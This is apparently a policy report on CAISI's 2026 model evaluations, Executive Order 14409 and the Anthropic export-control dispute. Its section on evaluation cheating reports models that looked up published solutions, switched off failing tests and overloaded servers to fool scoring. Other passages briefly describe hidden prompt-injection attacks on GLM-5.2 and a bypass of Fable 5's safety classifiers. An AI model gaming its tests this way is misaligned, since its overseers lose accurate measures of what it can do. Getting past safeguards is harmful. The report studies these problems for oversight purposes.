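CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method that examiners use when students have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. For this chart, CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

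GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). It should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving, and about 61 percent of those that V4 has a 10 percent chance of solving.

To express the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 with earlier American models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models over time and concluded that the leading American models tend to be roughly eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones.

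Chance has little effect on this figure compared with the choice of tests. If the American frontier rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in eight months, it gained about 58 points a month, so V4's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

### How much the eight months depend on the tests

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three of the nine tests: the hacking challenges, PortBench and the visual puzzles. On the other six, it was never more than seven points behind, and it beat Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on four of them. Based on those six tests alone, a couple of months would be a reasonable estimate of the lag.

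CAISI had good reasons to include the other three. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on the answers. The mathematics tests had become too easy to show differences between the leading models, since GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 percent on them. CAISI says it committed to the tests in advance and did not select them by their results. However, V4's hacking score was estimated from only some of the challenges.

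The weighting also affects the answer. The five subjects counted equally, so abstract reasoning, with one test in the published table, had as much influence as mathematics, with three. The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, but no single score describes V4 well on both mathematics and hacking, because it matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges.

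DeepSeek's own estimate of how far V4 trailed the frontier was closer to CAISI's than CAISI's announcement suggested. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published scores as putting V4 level with models about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper said V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The council considered this broadly consistent with other estimates of an American lead of about seven months.

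CAISI's tests also leave out much of what people use V4 for. DeepSeek's report on the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists Chinese writing as one of the main uses. In the company's own comparison of creative writing, V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on quality 77.5 percent of the time, although Anthropic's Opus 4.5 remained better on the hardest prompts. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in these results, but they would still be more useful to a publisher in Shanghai than hacking scores.

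Extending the result from one model to a whole country requires another assumption, because CAISI's chart covers only publicly released models and omits any stronger ones that companies in either country were keeping private. Analysts also disagreed about the trend. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, interpreted CAISI's result as showing that the gap was growing, but CAISI's text gives only the size of the gap, eight months.

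### Whether Chinese models are cheaper

In September 2025, NIST reported that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By the following spring, the result had mostly reversed. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost across the seven ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then used the developers' listed prices to compare what the two models cost to run on the tasks that both solved.

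At those prices, which model costs less depends on the mix of new input, stored input and output. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But for stored input that the model had recently read, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price, and its output was 23 percent cheaper. For an agent that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads a million stored ones and writes 20,000, V4 would cost about 8 percent more. If the agent reread three million, V4 would cost about 26 percent less. A company that runs V4 on its own computers pays for hardware and staff instead, and CAISI's comparison does not cover those costs.

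### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The two lags are not directly comparable because CAISI changed the tests after V4, so the two-month difference does not necessarily mean that China has gained on the United States. CAISI dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

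GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, which contradicted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 matched the American models in mathematics, but CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

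GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, so not all Chinese models had weak security. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

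GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse was uneven. It refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber questions but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so it cannot show how much the answers would help an attacker.

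CAISI tested the American models with their developers' blocking software and GLM-5.2 without any. The comparison is realistic for someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately, who would have no such protection, but less so for a business that adds its own filters. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals, so good results on these tests do not make an open-weight model safe from determined misuse.

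### Kimi K3, July 2026

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute together tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later and covered only hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two bodies could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

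Kimi K3 scored 32 percent there. It never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent, although CAISI had reported 21.4 percent earlier that month. They did not explain the 2.6-point difference, which is nearly three times CAISI's reported standard error. The difference is small compared with the American models' lead, but about a third as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

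The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so six and seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it initial access.

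### Models that cheat on their tests

All these scores rest on the assumption that a model solves a task the way the testers intended. In late 2025 NIST published a study by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI, who searched the records of past tests for cheating. They counted a model as cheating when it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had built it.

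This definition does not require the model to break a stated rule or understand that it is doing anything wrong. As CAISI's *Background* explains, the score is just as misleading whatever the model intended. Such behavior also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower than one that looks for shortcuts.

Some models found the answers instead of solving the problems. On Cybench, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, looked up published solutions to the hacking challenges online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 found newer versions of the software in which programmers had already fixed the bug. Others passed the automatic scoring without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed some coding tests by switching off the check that was failing. In CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular software flaw, several models instead overloaded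 the server until it stopped responding.

The testers could not read every record themselves, so they had AI models read them. They gave these reviewers the intended solutions and examples of what to look for, combined several reviewers' judgments, and at first made them overly suspicious so that they would miss less. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. CAISI acknowledged that the reviewers might still have missed some, so the rates are minimums:

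| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looking up answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fooling the scoring | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Fooling the scoring | 4.8% |

An average across models can understate how much cheating raises one model's score. The 0.2 percent on SWE-bench came from five models that each attempted 498 tasks, and all five successful cases of cheating were o4-mini's. They raised its score by one percentage point.

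Cheating on CVE-Bench could have inflated the American lead, because Anthropic's Opus 4 was among the models that cheated and had the highest CVE-Bench score in CAISI's published table, 66.7 percent against 36.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. If cheating accounted for 4.8 points of its score, Opus 4 would still lead by about 25 points. Opus 4 may have cheated more often than average, but its rate would have to be several times the average to erase the lead.

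Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the answer, and none guessed correctly. More capable models may succeed more often, which would make newer scores less reliable than older ones unless the tests improve too.

In response, CAISI cut off internet access during its coding tests and limited it during its hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote unclear instructions, such as a CVE-Bench prompt that did not specify that models had to use the listed flaw. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench with internet access while other testers ran it without, so their scores were not strictly comparable.

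Reading the full record can also reveal honest mistakes that don't show up in a final score. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, said that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked a flight, and missed errors in its planning.

### What the center has not published

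In its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI looks for weaknesses in a product or its safeguards and reports them privately, so that the company can fix them before an attacker finds them. Keeping the details private makes sense while a flaw is unfixed, but it also means that outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's and the center's accounts of how serious the flaws were and how well the fixes worked.

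In May 2026 NIST announced that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of leading models that had not been released. It did not list the models or say whether several tests of one model counted as one evaluation. The count probably excludes the assessments of Chinese models, because the center had no testing agreements with those companies. Apart from the Chinese assessments, the main published results are the two joint reports with Britain from 2024.

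The public therefore knows more about the center's view of Chinese models than of American ones. CAISI's finding that GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of hacking challenges is public only because CAISI used the model as a comparison for DeepSeek. The public does not know whether CAISI thought GPT-5.5 was dangerous, what it advised OpenAI to change, whether OpenAI followed that advice, or whether any developer delayed a release because of a government test.

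Outsiders also cannot repeat some of the published work because PortBench and the hijacking tests are private. In its cheating study, CAISI recommended that testers share their records, or at least a representative sample, and explain their methods where secrecy prevents sharing. The GLM-5.2 report explains its methods in detail but includes no records of individual runs.

By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its regular assessments, Head Topics reported. Some of its work still reached the public through the data company Scale AI, which in October released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The questions concern ordinary chemistry that someone could also misuse. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate,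 with the best reaching about 67 percent. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway.

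## The security agencies take the lead on cyber testing, April to August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing whether security agencies, instead of Commerce's center, should test such models. By August, President Trump had given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the lead on cyber testing.

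### What Mythos changed

Anthropic held Mythos back from full public release because of its cyber capabilities, and the NSA was testing it by May, according to unnamed people who spoke to Defense One (2026). The center's tests later confirmed those capabilities, with Mythos scoring well above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

The same skill helps defenders. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare newsletter, described how Mozilla had used Mythos and other models to find about 270 bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla credited much of this to the software it had built around the models, and said that even the older Opus 4.6 had found many unknown flaws. Mythos therefore probably drew attention to a danger that had already been growing.

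Until then, the administration had mostly resisted AI safety measures. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. In response to such reports, a White House official called talk of executive orders "speculation".

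### The May agreements and the missing announcement

On 5 May, a day after Axios reported the Pentagon plan, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center then had agreements with five leading American developers. The announcement also named Chris Fall as the center's director, whose predecessor had reportedly been removed after only days in the job.

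The new agreements allowed for testing in classified environments, which weakened one argument for moving the work elsewhere. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST had said only that the agreements "support" such testing. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, welcomed the agreements and called the center "the right institutional home" in government for evaluating models.

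The announcement then disappeared from Commerce's website. On 11 May a reporter's check of the site for Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error message at the old address, which later redirected visitors to the center's home page. That much is documented, but the reasons for the removal come from unnamed sources:

- Sources told the Washington Post that the center had removed the page on Friday 8 May because of "sensitivity" at the White House, as Uren recounted.
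- One person told the reporters of Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the center had received instructions to take it down while the White House worked out an executive order.
- CNN reported that the White House had ordered the deletion and that the center then had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings.

These accounts are consistent, though they may come partly from the same people. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, and NIST still listed voluntary agreements among the center's duties in November.

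### The dispute over who should test

The National Cyber Director proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted, according to the Washington Post, whose sources called the conflict a "knife fight". CNN's sources described a different proposal, to send testing through the NSA, which already worked with Commerce's center. Opponents said that only Commerce had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

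The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third side, officials who wanted light regulation. They seemed to gain influence quickly. Politico reported on 5 May that the administration was considering government vetting of AI models before release, and two days later that it was distancing itself from tighter rules. Few officials argued their side in public. Among those who did was Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who said Commerce should have a role alongside other agencies.

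The White House nevertheless kept drafting an order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, described a voluntary arrangement in which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump postponed the signing that month, then signed a revised version on 2 June.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump's order gave most of the work to the security agencies but did not create the proposed intelligence center. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified tests and threshold for "covered frontier models" and to design a voluntary framework for developers to share those models.

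The three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and Commerce, acting through NIST's director. In 1987, Congress required NIST to consider the NSA's advice on computer security but left the decision to civilian officials. Trump reversed those roles for AI cyber tests, with the NSA deciding and NIST advising.

Commerce has an even smaller part in deciding which models are covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting others at the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. Neither Commerce nor the Treasury is on that list, although the NSA is free to consult them.

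The text is usually read as having the NSA's director decide both the threshold and whether individual models meet it. This is also the more practical reading, because the NSA would know the classified tests best. The wording leaves some doubt, though, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold and could be read as covering only that. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the threshold, without naming an office.

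The order does not mention Commerce's center. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that its absence was "hard to ignore" and raised the question of whether its role was shrinking or only changing. A White House spokesperson answered that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda. Commerce declined to comment. Senator Budd raised the order in a letter of 30 June, along with reports that the center had to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

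Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. But it does not limit the licensing powers that BIS and other agencies have under other laws.

### When the 30 days end

The order says developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". These partners, which might include banks or the operators of power grids, get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use it. News reports have often mistakenly counted the 30 days from public release, perhaps because the May draft did.

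Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government would have to wait until 1 November, a month after the partners got the model. The draft's 90 days would have begun on 2 September, so in this example the final order gives the government access at almost the same time as the draft would have.

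How far ahead of public release the government gets access depends on how long the partners have the model. If they get it only a week before the public does, the government's access would begin at most 37 days before public release. If a developer skips the partner stage, the order does not specify which date the 30 days count back from. The draft had set a minimum of 90 days, while the order sets a maximum of 30, so a developer could follow the order by offering only a few days.

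### An imagined model, step by step

The table follows the same imagined model, assuming the developer cooperates throughout and the NSA decides that the model is covered.

| Step | Who acts | Whom they must consult | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials set the tests and threshold | The Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director makes the final determination | On the tests: the National Cyber Director, science adviser and Commerce through NIST. On the determination: the National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and others at Defense | The tests and the threshold, though officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
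| In July, the developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer and the government, with the NSA's director deciding on the usual reading | The same officials as for the determination | The tests behind the answer |
| On 1 September, the government gets access | The developer provides the model; the order does not name the agency that receives it | No one named | The developer's confidential information, under agreed terms |
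| In September, they choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together | No one named | The order does not require them to publish the list or the reasons |
| On 1 October, partners get the model | The developer | No one | Any terms the partners accept |
| On 1 December, the public gets the model | The developer | No one | The order does not require anyone to publish the test results |

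The order guarantees Commerce a say only at the first step. Commerce could still test the same model under its own agreement with the developer, and the order does not specify how officials should reconcile differing results.

The order also does not require the developer to fix anything. If the NSA found in September that the model could break into well-defended networks, the agency could warn the developer, advise against certain partners or ask for a delay, but it could not use section 3 to stop the release.

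### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The second task Trump gave the Treasury, in section 2 of the order, was to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with advice from the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies could take part voluntarily. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle.

AI tools make such coordination more useful. If ten companies scan the same free program with similar models, the volunteers who maintain it may receive ten reports of one flaw. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the scanning, confirm reported flaws, rank them by urgency and help distribute the fixes. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no figures on how well the system worked.

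Commerce was not among the agencies in the announcement, although NIST has long run the government's public database of known software flaws. Before Trump signed the order, one industry source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* questioned why the Treasury should lead on flaws in AI models, since that kind of work usually fell to CISA and NIST. The Treasury has close ties with banks, which are obvious targets. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

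A list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any attacker, so contributors have reason to care who can see it. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* noted that the Treasury had promised banks to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with sharing flaws across government. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that courts might later order companies to hand over what they had shared, though it said a 2015 law on sharing cyber information might offer some protection. The NSA takes part in the clearinghouse but also uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments. The order does not specify whether the agency may use the flaws that companies report.

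### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum and did not address Commerce. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service explained. It also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable.

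The order therefore has the NSA judge how dangerous the models are, while the memorandum says it should help the security agencies use the same models quickly. This could improve its tests, because an agency that relies on a model has good reason to learn its weaknesses. But a developer might wonder whether an early copy provided for a safety review would help the NSA plan its own operations. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, so whether that could happen depends largely on the framework's terms.

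### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, but the official said that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

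The next day, White House staff showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those attending agreed to the arrangement. However, the White House published no list of participants, and agreeing to the arrangement is a much smaller step than submitting a model.

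Everything known about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, gave the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- It leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
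- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several offices conduct the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage gives a better picture of what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find. It is unclear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. Limiting their access would address a gap in earlier oversight plans, because companies often use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

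The exclusion of open models drew criticism, partly because many of the best ones are Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. But Chinese developers would probably not send unreleased models to the NSA under any framework, and Commerce's center can test their open models once they are public. The exclusion probably matters more to American developers of open models, who worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering including open models.

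Secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not seen the framework might not volunteer because they knew too little about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document and relied largely on memory. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". These companies still did not know how to contact the government about a model or who would review it.

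The White House told Axios it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice, which suggests that reviews were not yet routine. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that the document was still unpublished. No public account appears to name a model that has completed the review or to define the role of Commerce's center in it. The officials from several offices may include the center's staff, but outsiders cannot tell.

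### The case for a security lead

The best argument for the change is that cyber tests depend on knowledge of real attacks, much of which is secret. The NSA has that knowledge, and its staff already have the clearances and secure computers that the tests require. Uren agreed that the intelligence agencies' expertise made it sensible to involve them, but he opposed giving them sole control.

The NSA could also act on what it learns. If its testers find that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, it can warn those who run the government's most sensitive networks, while Commerce's center would have to pass the finding to someone else.

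The security agencies had secret knowledge but may not have had enough people to run the tests. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA had mostly escaped cuts but had lost senior leaders in what the institute called a "politically motivated purge". The order did not specify how either agency would staff the new work. Replacing Commerce's center entirely would also have wasted its experience of testing unreleased models.

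### Criticisms and possible replies

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis by Mingyan (Iris) Liu published on 9 October 2026, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape review, and no qualified outsider could notice. Liu proposed that federally funded research centers, such as Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, check the evaluations. The government would still make the final decision, much as it does when outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them.

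These research centers already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add some time and cost, which Liu considered manageable. But they would be less independent of the government than of the industry. Under her plan, the Defense Department, which already sponsors much of their work, would choose them, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was wrong. They would still be better placed than anyone else outside government to find technical mistakes.

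The NSA's decision to label a model as covered does not oblige its developer to do anything, but lawyers at Ropes & Gray doubted that the consequences would stay limited. Once most large developers take part, customers and courts may treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out could look careless. The lawyers also noted that the criteria skip the public comment period that usually precedes a federal standard. A foreign developer's own government might also object to its giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

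Liu also criticized the order because it gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a powerful model. Early access could give a company a head start in fixing its systems, and perhaps a commercial advantage. She proposed that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization does. Secrecy is harder to justify for these criteria than for the tests, because a rule favoring companies whose software runs hospitals, for example, would reveal nothing about how the NSA attacks networks.

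Section 3 also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in a biology laboratory but harmless in the NSA's tests would not count as a covered frontier model. AI companies worry about biological and chemical weapons too, and Uren pointed out that these are not the NSA's specialty. The administration could answer that Mythos had made cyberattacks the most urgent problem, and that Commerce's center could continue its biological and chemical tests under its own agreements. But Trump rescinded the memorandum that had told the center and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to plan classified biological and chemical tests together.

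## The export-control order against Anthropic, June 2026

Executive Order 14409 let developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, Commerce issued an export-control order against Anthropic, and the company shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Commerce withdrew the export-control order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on its legality.

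### The earlier rule on model weights

Commerce had tried once before to put frontier models under export control. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run the model. A foreign customer who only types questions into it never receives the weights, so the rule did not restrict ordinary use.

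On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lawyers have since described the rule's status in different ways. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it rescinded, but the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis from the end of June 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, refers only to a "non-enforcement policy".

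Mayer Brown's description is probably more accurate. An agency normally has to publish a notice in the Federal Register to remove a rule, and the May announcement only promised one. The rule therefore seems to have stayed formally in place while BIS declined to enforce it. This made little difference to Anthropic, because Commerce cited other powers in June 2026.

### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, meant for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

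David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Fortune (2026), frantic calls between Anthropic and the White House followed, but the company could not persuade officials that the bypass was minor.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026).

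Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while evaluating the new models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

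Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. He lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

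In a third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. The letter, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had seen Fable 5 identify only a few minor flaws, all already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would essentially stop all frontier model releases.

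Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable 5 had gone further and written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce such code.

Sacks described the same bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He called the order a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The administration published no evidence for this, and Anthropic ran its comparison itself, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the bypass was.

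Officials could have had reason to worry even if Anthropic's comparison was correct. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Someone who gets past the safeguards for a harmless task might, with more work, get past them for a dangerous one that weaker models cannot do.

Anthropic answered that it had built in a safety margin. Small AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's replies. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a bypass can get some of these through without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon technique had done only that, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

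During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocked a request, Fable 5 would tell the user and pass the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Some observers suspected that the order had little to do with the bypass. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility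 to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and the government also asked Anthropic's main competitor to limit a release that month, so hostility alone does not explain the episode well.

### What the center's testers did

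Anthropic said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center does not appear to have published its results. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, but Axios' account of the letter does not mention the center. It is therefore unclear whether the tests persuaded Lutnick or only supported a decision he reached in the talks.

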